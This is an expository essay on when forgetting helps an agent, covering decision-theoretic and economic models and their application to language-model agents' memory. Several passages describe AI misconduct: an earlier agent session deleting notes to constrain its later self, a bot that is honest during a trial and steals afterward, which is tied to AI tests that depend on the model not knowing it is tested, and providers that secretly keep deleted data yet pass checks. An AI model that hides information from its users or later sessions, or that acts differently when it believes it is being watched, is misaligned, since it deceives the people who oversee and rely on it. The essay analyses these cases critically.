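A designer who can't restore all of an agent's memory has to choose which part to restore. In Berker and colleagues' version, the designer may split information sets *k* times and wants the splits that most raise the value of the best plan. Choosing these splits is also NP-hard, even if the designer can instantly look up the value of the best plan after any combination of splits. The proof encodes a known hard puzzle, in which one has to choose sets of three items from a given collection so that each item on a list is in exactly one chosen set.

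### When more recall allows a worse outcome

An agent that merely reaches an equilibrium among its successive selves may do worse with more recall. Berker and colleagues give a one-player example. Another is an agent that chooses left or right twice and earns 1 for "left, left", a small amount ε for "right, left", and nothing otherwise. If it forgets its first choice, it has one rule for the second, and left is always the better second choice. It then does best to go left first too, so the only equilibrium earns 1.

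If the agent remembers its first choice, it can have one rule for what to do after left and another for what to do after right. Suppose it plans to go right and then left, but would go right if it had started with left. Starting with left would then earn nothing, so the agent prefers to start with right and earn ε. It has no reason to change its rule for what to do after left, because it never starts with left. This plan is now an equilibrium under both causal and evidential decision theory. The better plan is still an equilibrium, but an agent that settles on the worse one earns only ε.

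Berker and colleagues see this as a fault in the definitions of equilibrium, since a lone agent could always ignore the extra information. Stricter definitions rule out the bad plan by assuming that the agent occasionally takes each possible action by mistake. An agent that sometimes went left first would find that its rule for what to do next was wrong. With perfect recall, only optimal plans satisfy the stricter definitions.

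Restoring only part of an agent's memory can still cause harm. Suppose that in the penalty shoot-out "right, right" earns 2, "left, left" earns 1 and a mismatch earns nothing. With a separate rule for each pick, the shooter could get stuck on "left, left". If he couldn't tell the two picks apart, he would have one rule for both, and his only evidential equilibrium would be always to go right. Giving him a step counter lets him tell them apart, which adds the worse equilibrium. Berker and colleagues give an example in which partial recall adds a worse equilibrium even under the stricter evidential definition.

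Neither example makes forgetting rational for an agent that can choose its whole plan, since the best plan is still available. But they matter to a designer whose training method improves one rule at a time, because a larger memory gives that method more suboptimal plans where it can get stuck.

Berker and colleagues prove that in some problems, every evidential equilibrium earns at least half as much as the best plan. Suppose, for example, that several sessions each choose which files to check, and the payoff is the number of distinct errors they find in total. The result applies because checking an extra file never reduces the payoff, and adds less if other sessions have already found some of its errors.

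### Economic models of chosen memory

Economists have studied similar choices in people. In James Dow's 1991 work on search, a shopper looking for a low price can remember earlier prices only in broad categories, and chooses those categories to suit the search.

A shopper who visits two shops illustrates the value of such a memory. The shops' prices are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and at the second shop she can buy or go back to the first at no cost. If she remembers nothing about the first price, she should buy at the second shop whenever its price is below 1/2, and she pays 0.375 on average. If she remembers the exact price, she pays 1/3 on average. With one bit, she does best to record whether the first price was above or below 1/2, and her average falls to about 0.344. That bit saves her 1/32, while remembering the exact price would save only another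 1/96, so if each bit cost 1/50, she should pay for only one.

Wilson (2014) studies an agent who receives a long series of signals about an unknown fact but has only a finite number of memory states. *Optimal Memory Retention with Learning from Forgetting* (Görgülü, 2025) summarises the model: the agent sees its current memory state but cannot recall the signals that led to it, and the question is how best to summarise them. Unlike the agent in the two-coin problem, who sees both coins before storing anything, Wilson's agent has to decide what to discard before knowing which signals will follow, much like a language-model agent that repeatedly rewrites a summary of fixed length.

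In a model by Afrouzi and colleagues (2023), also described by Görgülü, information can be stored but unavailable for a decision. The decision maker can use the latest observation without effort but must choose which older ones to retrieve from long-term memory, and more informative sets take more effort to retrieve. The model explains why people in a forecasting experiment overreacted to recent observations. A similar agent might reasonably leave an old file unopened even if storing it took no effort.

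Görgülü's own model concerns a person who forgets unless she makes an effort to remember. She learns some material, reviews it later, and earns 1 if she recalls it in a test. If the material has difficulty ω, between 0 and 1, and she puts effort *e* into the review, she recalls it with probability 1 − ω + ω*R*(*e*), where *R* is the probability of recalling the most difficult material. The effort costs *c*(*e*). At the best level of effort,

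E[ω] × *R*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*),

so she studies until a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to her expected reward. This is the keep-or-delete threshold for an agent that can choose how likely it is to remember something. If she tries to recall the material before the review and fails, she raises her estimate of its difficulty and studies harder.

In Görgülü's laboratory experiment, participants memorised pairs of words and paid for extra time to review them. They bought more time when they expected a longer wait before the review. Those who did worse in a practice quiz than they had predicted also chose to study for longer. These results support the idea that people anticipate forgetting and spend money to limit it. The participants would forget the words unless they acted, but an agent's note usually stays in its file until something removes it. An agent that never checks whether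 its notes are worth keeping will therefore tend to keep too many.

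## Can forgetting protect an agent from its later self?

An agent may delete a note, even if storing it takes no resources, because it expects its later self to act on the note in a way it now opposes. In this case the two selves have different preferences, whereas in the coin problem and the driver's problem the agent had reasons to change its plan even though its preferences stayed the same.

Economists often model such a conflict as present bias, in which a person multiplies the value of anything in the future by a factor β below one. Suppose β is 1/2, and a task takes effort worth 6 and brings a benefit worth 10 a day later. The day before the task, both are in the future, so she halves both and values the task at 5 − 3 = 2. When the day comes, she halves only the benefit, so the task is worth 5 − 6 = −1 to her and she puts it off. An ordinary discount factor, which shrinks value by the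 same proportion for each day of delay, does not cause this reversal.

### When knowing a risk does harm

Suppose a shortcut saves work worth 1 now but may cause damage worth 3 later. The probability of damage, *p*, is either 0.5 or 0.9, and both are equally likely. The earlier self learns which it is, and the later self decides whether to take the shortcut.

The earlier self counts the damage in full and values the shortcut at 1 − 3*p*. This is −0.5 at the lower risk and −1.7 at the higher one, so the earlier self never wants the shortcut. The later self counts only half the damage and values the shortcut at 1 − 1.5*p*, which is 0.25 at the lower risk and −0.35 at the higher one.

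If the later self knows the risk, it takes the shortcut when *p* is 0.5. This happens half of the time, and the earlier self then loses 0.5, for an average loss of 0.25. If the later self has forgotten the risk, it relies on the average of 0.7. The shortcut is then worth −0.05 to it, so it abstains and the earlier self loses nothing. The argument that more memory never hurts fails here because it assumes that the agent can ignore whatever it would be better off not knowing, while this later self could ignore the note but doesn't want to.

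With other numbers, forgetting does harm. Suppose the risk is 0.3 with probability 1/4 and 0.9 with probability 3/4. When the risk is 0.3, both selves want the shortcut, which is worth 0.1 to the earlier self. A later self that knows the risk takes the shortcut only in that case, so the earlier self gains 0.025 on average. A later self that has forgotten the risk uses the average risk of 0.75, values the shortcut at −0.125 and never takes it, so the earlier self loses that gain.

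The loss is larger if the later self would take the shortcut when uninformed. If risks of 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely, the average risk is 0.6 and the shortcut is worth 0.1 to the later self. The uninformed later self therefore always takes the shortcut, and the earlier self loses 0.8 on average. If the later self had known the risk, the earlier self would have gained 0.05 on average.

The two selves disagree only when the risk is between 1/3 and 2/3. Forgetting can help the earlier self if the facts would often put the later self's estimate of the risk in this range, and if the later self abstains when it knows only the average risk.

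Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, find the same trade-off for a person who is unsure of her ability, θ. A project costs her effort *c* and later pays *V* with probability θ. With an ordinary discount factor δ, her earlier self wants her to try if θ is above *c*/(δ*V*), but her later self tries only if θ is above *c*/(βδ*V*). If she would try without knowing θ, learning it stops her from trying when θ is below the lower threshold, which helps, but also when θ is between the two thresholds, where her earlier self wants her to try. If she would not try without knowing θ, learning it can only help.

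People with more self-confidence have more to lose from learning their ability. Bénabou and Tirole prove that if one person avoids this information to protect her confidence, anyone with higher initial confidence will too. They use the same model to explain why some people drink before a test or prepare badly for it, so that a poor result reveals little about their ability.

Their analysis builds on *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000), which studies a person deciding whether to consume something that may harm her later. She can learn about the harm by sampling at no cost, but she cannot commit to what she will consume or learn in future. In some equilibria, she stops sampling before she knows the answer. Carrillo and Mariotti show that all of these equilibria leave her successive selves better off than learning everything would.

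Ignorance can also serve the impatient self. *Strategic self-ignorance* describes an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of participants ignored free calorie information, and at-risk participants ate significantly more calories as a result. In the accompanying model, people avoid the information because it would make them feel guilty about indulging. So someone who avoids information isn't necessarily protecting her future self.

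### A poor memory can work like a deadline

In the shortcut example, the agent forgets a fact. *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (Ericson, 2014) studies people who may forget a task. A person can do the task once, which makes her worse off in that period and better off in the next. If she remembers the task in one period, she remembers it in the next with probability ρ. Once she forgets it, she never remembers it again.

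Suppose the task takes effort worth 4 and later brings a benefit worth 10, β is 1/2, and there is no other discounting. Judged in advance, the task is worth 10 − 4 = 6. Doing it now is worth 10/2 − 4 = 1 to a present-biased person. If she wrongly believes that she will be free of present bias tomorrow, she expects to do the task then if she remembers it. That prospect is worth 6ρ/2 = 3ρ to her now, so she acts at once if ρ is below 1/3. With a better memory, she puts the task off every day and, without a deadline, never does it.

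Someone who knows about her own bias can't count on acting tomorrow. In one of Ericson's equilibria, she acts with a fixed probability in each period, just high enough to make her indifferent between acting and waiting. With the numbers above, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers this probability from 1/2 to 1/8 and the expected value of the task, judged in advance, from 4 to 2.5.

She benefits because she expects to forget. If she wrongly believes her memory is good, she delays and then forgets. Ericson therefore finds that unexpected reminders help people, but expected ones can make them worse off by encouraging delay. People may also be too confident in their memory for the mechanism to work well. In an earlier experiment by Ericson, participants' choices implied that they saw at least a 75% chance of remembering to claim a delayed payment, but only about half claimed it.

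In these examples the task takes the same effort every day, so waiting has no advantage. If the effort varies, a person with a good memory can wait for an easy day. Better memory then helps people whose β is close to one, but it harms present-biased people who were already very likely to act at once. A person who understands her bias may turn down a free reminder, and one who doesn't may pay for a reminder that makes her worse off.

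### What a missing note reveals

If an agent reads a note before deleting it, its later self may work out why the note is missing. In the first shortcut example, the earlier self wants to delete the note only if it gives the risk as 0.5, since a risk of 0.9 already deters the later self. But if it deletes the note only when the risk is 0.5, the later self can infer that risk from the missing note and will take the shortcut.

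The earlier self would also have to delete many of the notes that say 0.9. If it deletes a fraction *d* of them and all of the others, a later self that finds no note estimates the risk as

(0.5 + 0.9*d*)/(1 + *d*).

The later self abstains only if this is at least 2/3, so *d* must be at least 5/7. But an earlier self that has read a risk of 0.9 gains nothing by deleting the note, because the later self will abstain either way. If deletion takes even slight effort, the earlier self will keep the note, and the scheme fails. A rule to delete every risk report unread would avoid this problem, but the earlier self would have to adopt the rule before it knew the risk.

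An agent that sometimes loses memories by accident can hide from its later self that it discarded others on purpose. Hagenbach and Koessler (2021), in *Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent*, study an agent whose two selves have the same preferences, including preferences about what they believe, such as enjoying the thought that she is talented. If storage never fails, the later self can treat a missing memory as bad news. For several broad classes of preferences, there is then an equilibrium in which the agent stores everything.

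Hagenbach and Koessler show that this equilibrium disappears if storage sometimes fails by accident, the possible facts form a continuous range, and beliefs matter enough to the agent. A missing memory may then be an accident, so the agent can forget some bad news without revealing that it was bad. In one class of problems, she remembers only sufficiently good news if forgetting does little practical harm, and otherwise only very good or very bad news. Hiding deletions is much harder in the two-note shortcut example. If the earlier self deleted only the notes that say 0.5, accidents would have to destroy at least 5/7 of the other notes to hide this.

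Bénabou and Tirole combine selective memory with present bias. A person either receives bad news about her ability or receives no news, which is a good sign. She can make bad news harder to recall, for example by avoiding reminders of it, but she knows that she has this tendency. If she recalls no bad news, the probability that there was none is

*r* = *q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − λ)),

where *q* is the initial probability of no bad news and λ is the probability that she recalls bad news if she received it. If *q* is 1/2 and she suppresses all bad news, *r* is also 1/2, so the absence of bad memories tells her nothing.

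If suppressing bad news is free, a person with weak present bias remembers all of it and a person with strong bias suppresses all of it. For intermediate levels of bias, there are equilibria in which she remembers all, some or none of it. Remembering and suppressing are both self-reinforcing habits, because her habit affects how much confidence she gains from recalling no bad news. If she usually suppresses it, she gains little, so suppressing more is unlikely to make her overconfident. Suppression is riskier if she usually remembers bad news, because recalling none would then make her too confident.

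But a person who suppresses bad news can't fully trust her memory when the news was good, and may then try too little. Bénabou and Tirole show that if effort costs are spread evenly from zero to a high enough level, suppressing all bad news makes her worse off on average than remembering it all. She may still suppress it, because she decides after the bad news arrives. Suppression can make her better off if effort costs are rarely high enough to deter her when she recalls no bad news. They quote Charles Darwin, who made it a rule to write down immediately any fact that went against his results, because he found he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

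### When remembering lapses helps

A record of past behaviour can also restrain the later self. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) considers a person who doesn't know how strong her will is. She can't accurately recall how strong a past temptation felt, so she judges her willpower by what she did. If she gives in today and remembers it tomorrow, she may conclude that she is weak-willed and not try to resist, which gives her a reason to resist today.

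In this model, a weak-willed person resists temptation more often if she is more likely to remember a lapse. Judged in advance, she is also better off if she always remembers her lapses than if she never does, because forgetting would remove the penalty that deters her from lapsing.

The agent would still like to forget a lapse once it has happened, so it isn't obvious why she would keep an honest record. Bénabou and Tirole find an equilibrium in which she writes in a journal after resisting temptation and leaves the page blank after giving in. A convincing false entry would take too much effort, and she later reads a blank page as a lapse. The journal therefore works without her writing down her failures, and she resists more often with it than without it.

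Remembering lapses can harm a person who can't tell good excuses from bad ones. If she is strong-willed, she may resist even when giving in would be sensible, because she fears she will later take it as a sign of weakness. Bénabou and Tirole give anorexia as an example, and argue that such a person would typically be better off if she could forget about controlling her weight.

### Looking the information up again

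Even if the later self can't infer a deleted fact, it may be able to find it again. In the first shortcut example, knowing the risk would let it take the shortcut half of the time, with an average gain of 0.25 by its own standards when it does. It will therefore look up the risk if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 0.125. Deleting the note offers little protection if the original report is easy to find.

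In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, people sometimes decline free information when they have further choices ahead of them. A person who learns something today also informs her later selves, whose choices she may want to restrain. A later self making a single, final choice has no such reason to decline information.

Human memories can return without a deliberate search. *How Forgetting Aids Homo Ignorans* describes a model in which cues in a person's surroundings make a memory easier to retrieve, so someone who wants to keep an event out of mind has to avoid its cues. Schooler concludes that the best way to stay ignorant of something is never to encode it. An agent can similarly leave a report unopened, and that decision reveals nothing about the report's contents.

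The later self may also need the fact for another choice. Suppose it must state whether the risk is 0.5 or 0.9, and both selves value a correct answer at 1. It always gets 1 with the note, but has to guess without it and averages 1/2. The earlier self still gains 0.25 on the shortcut by forgetting, but it loses 0.5 on the question, so it should keep the note.

### Removing the option instead

The earlier self could also block the shortcut, for example by deleting the command that performs it. This is a commitment device, an action an agent takes now to remove a later option or make it less attractive. The table gives the earlier self's average payoff in the three shortcut examples if blocking is free.

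| Possible risks | Keep the note | Forget the risk | Always block | Block after reading the risk, if the shortcut is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 0.9, equally likely | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 (chance 1/4) or 0.9 (chance 3/4) | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.05 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.05 |

Blocking after reading the risk does at least as well as every other policy in all three cases. It doesn't depend on what the later self believes, so the later self can't undo it by guessing the risk or looking it up.

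Whether forgetting helps depends heavily on the later self's beliefs and preferences. If the later self in the first example gives the damage a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.5, it values the shortcut at about 0.06 when it knows only the average risk, so it always takes the shortcut. The earlier self then loses 1.1 on average, compared with 0.25 if it had kept the note. Forgetting helps in this example only if the weight is between about 0.48 and 0.67. Below this range, an uninformed later self takes the shortcut, and above it, even an informed one abstains.

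Blocking an option can be a disadvantage if the later self needs the same command for other work or if circumstances change. For example, the shortcut may become harmless if a colleague makes a full backup, and an agent that forgot the old risk instead of blocking the shortcut can still take it. Forgetting is therefore most useful when the earlier self can't block the option, or would give up too much by blocking it.

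### Which assumptions could hold for an artificial agent?

These models describe people, but the shortcut example needs only an earlier and a later decision maker who weigh the same outcomes differently, whether or not human impatience is the cause. For a language-model agent, the difference could come from its instructions. In one session it might have instructions to protect a company's records for years to come, and in a later one to finish the database migration tonight. If the later instructions lead the agent to give future data loss half as much weight, the numbers are the same as before. Bénabou and Tirole note that people have reasons to manage one another's beliefs even when everyone's preferences are consistent over time, for example in relations between employers and workers.

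The earlier session would also have to care about what happens after it ends and know roughly how the later prompt will change the agent's priorities. The second condition is hard to meet, because misjudging the weight by 0.05 was enough to make a useful deletion harmful. An agent that cannot predict its next prompt has little basis for choosing what to hide from the later session.

The result also depends on how the later session interprets a missing note. If it runs on the same model as the earlier session, it may be able to work out which notes it would have deleted in that session's place. But it may also treat the gap as meaningless. Bénabou and Tirole argue that self-deception would be very easy for people who took their memories at face value in this way. Finding out how a particular model interprets such gaps would take experiments.

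Ericson's argument is harder to apply, because it requires an agent that keeps postponing a task it wanted done. Giving sessions different prompts does not necessarily cause this. For example, a session told to value speed might act sooner than the earlier session would like.

Calling this "protection" takes the earlier self's side. Ericson measures welfare as a person with correct beliefs would judge it before the task becomes available, and notes that other measures exist. Ericson's measure is reasonable for someone who regrets procrastinating. But an agent's later prompt may come from a user who has changed her mind for good reasons. If an earlier session deleted notes to defend its old objective, it withheld information from her.

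## Can forgetting make an agent more credible to others?

Deleting a note may change what other people do as well as what the agent itself does later. Losing information never helps a lone agent that has fixed preferences and an optimal plan and can store information without using up resources. But a customer may treat an agent differently if she knows it can't use certain information against her later.

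The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a player can gain by limiting its own options. This works only if the other players believe it has done so. Schlegel and Sun apply the idea to memory.

### Forgetting as a move that others can see

Schlegel and Sun start with a game in which every player has perfect recall, then give one player the pill described earlier, which merges some of that player's later information sets. The player may take it once, before any of its own moves, and taking it doesn't change the payoffs. The pill can erase something the player already knows or keep the player from remembering something it learns later. The player can't recover a forgotten fact, even by looking it up.

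In the model, the player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see it do so. An agent that wants to restrain its later self may have to disguise a deletion, but one that wants to reassure other people needs them to see the deletion and believe it worked. The model assumes they do both.

### The forgetful monopolist

Schlegel and Sun credit one of their examples to Wei Dai, who also wrote about the absent-minded driver. A shopkeeper with no competitors can sell a customer at most one item a day for two days, and the customer cannot store an item overnight. The most she would pay for an item, *v*, is the same on both days. The shopkeeper knows only that *v* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each item costs him nothing to supply.

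Suppose he remembers whether she bought on the first day. If he charges *p* that day, she buys only if *v* is above some cutoff *k*, so on the second day he knows which side of *k* she is on. His best price after a refusal is *k*/2. His best price after a sale is *k*, as long as *k* is at least 1/2. A customer whose *v* is exactly *k* gains *k* − *p* by buying on the first day, and nothing on the second. If she waits, she gains *k*/2. These are equal when *k* = 2*p*, so the shopkeeper's average earnings are

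(1 − *k*)(*k*/2 + *k*) + (*k*/2)(*k*/2) = 1.5*k* − 1.25*k*².

The first term comes from customers who buy on both days, and the second from those who buy only on the second day. The total is highest at *k* = 0.6. He therefore charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 after a sale or 0.3 after a refusal, and earns 0.45. Schlegel and Sun give the same total, but they swap two of the probabilities in their printed sum, which would come to 0.39.

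The shopkeeper loses sales on the first day because of his memory. Customers with *v* between 0.3 and 0.6 could afford the first price, but buying would double the next day's price. They would end up with one item for 0.3 whether they bought on the first day or waited, and in this equilibrium they wait.

Now suppose the customer knows the seller won't recognise her. Nothing she does today can affect tomorrow's price, so she has no reason to hold back. Each day he treats her as a stranger and charges 0.5. She buys on both days if *v* is at least 0.5, and he earns 0.5 on average. He would earn the same if he could commit in advance to a price of 0.5, which is why Schlegel and Sun call forgetting a substitute for commitment.

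| Shopkeeper | First-day price | Second-day price after a sale | Second-day price after a refusal | He earns | She gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly remembers | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Forgets, and she knows it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Secretly remembers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.281 |

Other pricing models give similar results. Laussel, Long and Resende, in *The curse of knowledge*, find that a monopolist earns more by charging a constant, uniform price than by using purchase histories to sort customers into groups. Cotton (2005), in *Can forgetful sellers be better off?*, finds that long-run average prices can be higher when sellers have imperfect information about past sales.

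### A shopkeeper who only pretends to forget

The last row of the table describes a shopkeeper who secretly remembers while the customer believes that he forgets. He earns 0.25 on the first day. If she bought, he charges 0.5 again, which adds another 0.25 on average. If she refused, he knows that *v* is below 0.5 and charges 0.25. She accepts half the time, which adds 0.0625 and brings the total to 0.5625. The low price reveals that he remembers, but there is no third day for her to respond.

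A customer who understands this will want proof. Suppose she thinks he secretly remembers with probability *s*. If he charges 0.5 on the first day, she buys only if *v* is at least 1/(2 − *s*). When *s* is 1/3, this cutoff is 0.6. A shopkeeper who really forgets and charges 0.5 on both days then earns 0.2 on the first day and 0.25 on the second, for a total of 0.45. Her suspicion therefore cancels his entire gain from forgetting.

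### Alice and the investment bot

Berker and colleagues describe a game in which forgetting helps both sides. Alice has a small amount of money, ε, and can try an investment bot called Bobble, starting with a free trial. If the bot cheats in the trial, the game ends and Alice receives a small compensation. If it behaves honestly, it gains access to her money, which it can invest for her or steal.

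| What happens | Bot's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away at the start | 0 | ε |
| The bot cheats in the trial | 0 | 2ε |
| The bot is honest both times | 2 | 1 |
| The bot is honest in the trial, then steals | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the bot cannot tell the trial from the real account and is honest with probability *p* each time. If Alice trusts it, it earns 2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − *p*² on average. This is highest when *p* = 1, so the bot is always honest, and Alice can safely trust it. It also has no reason to change its mind later. An honest bot is equally likely to be in the trial or the real account, so cheating once would earn it 0 or 3, an average of 1.5, while staying honest earns 2.

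A bot with perfect recall would be honest in the trial and then steal the money. Alice expects this and walks away. Giving the bot perfect recall therefore lowers its payoff from 2 to 0 and hers from 1 to ε.

The bot's uncertainty, which some tests of AI systems also rely on, fully protects Alice only if the bot doesn't gain too much from stealing. With the other payoffs unchanged, the bot is always honest if stealing earns it 4 or less. If stealing earned it 6, its best rule would be to be honest with probability 3/4, and it would steal her money 3/16 of the time. Alice would still do better to trust it if ε is small.

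Alice can tolerate more doubt than the shopkeeper's customer. If she thinks the bot secretly remembers with probability *s*, trusting it earns her 1 − *s* on average. When ε is 0.1, she should trust it unless *s* is above 90%. But hidden recall raises the bot's earnings from 2 to 3, so its owner has a reason to install it. If Alice can't check, she should expect every owner to install it, and walk away.

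### Inspecting information before buying it

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't judge information without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they have no reason to pay for it.

Suppose a report is worth 10 to a buyer with probability 0.4, and otherwise nothing. A buyer that can't inspect it will pay at most 4. If the owner of a useful report could get 6 for it elsewhere, he won't sell it for 4. The buyer can then expect to be offered only useless reports, and trade stops. But a buyer that can read the report, and will forget it if no sale is made, will pay up to 10 for a useful one. They can then agree on any price between 6 and 10.

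Schlegel and Sun's example is a US agent who wants to sell a list of American agents to the KGB. The KGB pays through an intermediary, then holds him in custody while it checks the names. If it wants the list, he keeps the money and goes free. If it doesn't, the people who read it take the pill, he returns the money and they release him. The KGB can also make him take the pill, so that he can't sell the names again.

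A buyer that declines still learns something, because it remembers that it looked and declined. In the formal version, the world can be in one of four states. The buyer's best action differs between states 1 and 2, but the difference between states 3 and 4 matters only to a third party. A buyer that declines and forgets can infer that the state is 3 or 4, but not which, so the seller can still sell the answer to someone else.

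In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), agents powered by language models traded in a simulated market of this kind. Buyers could inspect information and then forget it, and they got better results when they inspected it. The researchers controlled the simulation, though, so the sellers faced no risk of hidden copies.

Secure computation avoids the need to forget. *Raziel* (2018) presents it as a solution to Arrow's problem, since it lets a buyer value information without seeing it. But secure computation is slower than ordinary computation.

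### Forgetting a threat

Forgetting can also weaken a threat that depends on reputation. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a mafia extorts money from a different business each day. The owner offers a high or a low payment, and the mafia either accepts it or kills him. Owners know what happened to earlier victims and fear that the mafia may be reckless and kill anyone who makes a low offer. This gives even a rational mafia a reason to kill after a low offer, because later owners will then pay more. So every owner makes a high offer.

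An owner who takes the pill alone gains nothing, because the mafia would still kill him to frighten the others. But if all the owners take it together while the mafia watches, none of them can then react to the mafia's past actions, so a rational mafia has no reason to refuse a low offer. If the owners were sessions of one agent, every session would have to forget.

The owners also have to be fairly sure that the mafia is rational. Suppose a high payment is 10, a low payment is 2, and an owner counts his own death as a loss of 1,002. If the mafia is reckless with probability *p*, a low offer costs him 2 + 1,000*p* on average, so he should make one only if *p* is below 0.8%.

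### Copies that survive deletion

The shopkeeper and the bot's owner would both profit from a hidden copy. Even when nobody intends to cheat, deletion often leaves copies behind. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe a user who tells an assistant her new door code. The assistant writes a summary of the day, a separate note of the code and, later, a profile based on the summary. If she deletes her message, the summary, note and profile may all still contain the code, and so may a backup. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, an attacker who held all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. In mem0, an open-source memory program, the delete command wrote the deleted text into a history table.

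Ameur and colleagues propose to encrypt each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to a message then makes everything derived from it unreadable, including in old backups. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets under this system, but the system also destroys memories that the message hardly affected. Forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from four turns at a time.

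In these tests, the attacker gains access after the deletion, but a shopkeeper who runs his own system could copy the keys beforehand. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that no storage scheme can remove information that is already in the model's weights, repeated in other records, or copied out before the deletion request.

Commercial assistants have similar problems. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five of them details about invented people, deleted all the memories and asked about those details. All five still revealed some, with average leakage rates ranging from 2.1% for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT. Users also can't rely on the list of saved memories to check what an assistant can reveal, because before deletion, specific questions revealed about 21 percentage points more of the personal attributes than the lists did.

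Telling an agent to forget is even weaker. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), an agent told to forget appeared to have done so on a single test, but a set of six probes recovered the information every time. A provider that cheats may be harder to catch. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites work in which a provider secretly keeps data and still passes a later check.

### What secure hardware can prove

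Schlegel and Sun suggest enforcing forgetting with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that its operating system cannot read or alter. The hardware can also give outsiders signed evidence of which program it ran, which is called remote attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure:

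1. The hardware computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the program as it loads.
2. The program runs and requests a signed document that contains this hash and another hash of its input and output.
3. The outsider checks the signature, compares the program's hash with that of the published code, and confirms that the input and output match.

Jin and colleagues used this method to prove that an agent's responses had passed through a safety filter. They simulated changes to the filter, the document and the responses, and the checks detected every change. Running the filter and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer with the secure hardware than without it.

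In an information market, the published program could read the seller's report, output only "buy" or "decline", and erase the report if it declines. If only this program can decrypt the report, the seller has good evidence that the buyer kept no copy. *MemTrust* (2026) proposes running an agent's entire memory system inside such hardware.

Attestation proves what one program did, but it can't prove that no copy of the information exists elsewhere. The shopkeeper might still recognise the customer's face or find her name in his payment records. He would do better to prove that his prices come from a program that receives no information about the buyer. Then it doesn't matter what he remembers, as long as she can check the proof for every price he offers her.

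The program may have flaws that let information out. It may also rely on outside services. Jin and colleagues' agent, for example, sends text to a language model run by another company, so anyone checking the proof has to decide whether to trust that company. Even an approved output can leak information. If the buyer's program could choose its offer to the cent, it could encode part of the report in the price.

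Someone with physical access to the machine can defeat the hardware too. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets through a device inserted between the memory modules and their slots. According to *πCreds* (2026), an attacker can use such a device to extract the key that signs the evidence, which makes the evidence worthless. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections.

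This weakness matters most when the person making the promise owns the machine. The shopkeeper has access to his own computer, and a single successful attack could let him deceive every customer. He could rent a machine in a guarded data centre, which is harder to attack according to *TEE Anchor*. But his customers would then have to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

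Even imperfect proof can be useful. A shopkeeper who charges 0.5 gains from forgetting once the customer thinks the chance of cheating is below one in three, and Alice may need much less reassurance.

### Who loses when a player forgets?

When the shopkeeper forgets, he earns 0.05 more, but the customer's average gain falls by 0.075. Everyone with *v* above 0.3 is worse off, and those with *v* between 0.3 and 0.5 no longer buy anything. In this example, a privacy rule that made shops delete purchase histories would raise the shopkeeper's profits and hurt the customers it was meant to protect, at least if they care only about prices.

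A customer does slightly better with a shopkeeper who pretends to be forgetful than with one who really is, because the pretender gives her a discount if she refuses the first price. The deception harms shopkeepers who really do forget, since suspicious customers will hold back from buying.

Forgetting leaves both sides better off in Alice's game, and in the extortion example only the mafia loses. But forgetting can also help two parties make a deal that harms others. If the KGB and its informant can rely on each other to forget, the sale is more likely to go through, and the American agents on the list will suffer.

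## How well does the theory fit language-model agents that manage their memory?

The theory assumes that an agent can work out the best plan for what to remember, but a language-model agent mostly follows its developer's instructions and the habits it acquired in training. Since 2025, several research groups have trained agents to decide what to store and what to drop, so we can compare some of these habits with the plans that are optimal under the theory.

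### How agents store and drop information

Anthropic's compaction and context editing trim the text in an agent's context. Many agents also keep short notes outside the context, and a search program copies in a few when they seem relevant.

A common way to manage such a store is to have a model respond to each new fact by adding a note, updating one, deleting one or changing nothing. The mem0 program uses written instructions to tell the model which operation to choose. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. A man says he has adopted a dog called Buddy, and later that he has adopted another called Scout. A model that follows instructions alone treats the second statement as a contradiction, so it deletes its notes about Buddy and adds one about Scout. After training, the model updates the old note to mention both dogs.

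In the theory's terms, the deletion puts a man with one dog and a man with two into the same information set. Even a deletion that follows the instructions can do this. In one example that Yan and colleagues give their model, the store contains "Loves cheese pizza" and the new fact is "Dislikes cheese pizza". The correct response in the example is to delete the old note without adding a new one. The agent can then no longer tell from its notes whether the user dislikes cheese pizza or has never mentioned it.

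We can draw such a system as a limited-memory influence diagram. Each choice of operation is a memory node, with arrows from the new fact and from the notes the search finds. Each answer is an ordinary decision, with arrows from the question and from the notes found for it. The search program is a chance node between the store and whatever reads it. A long conversation contains many memory nodes, because the model chooses an operation for each new fact. Each choice affects which notes are there for the next.

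### Training a writer for a fixed reader

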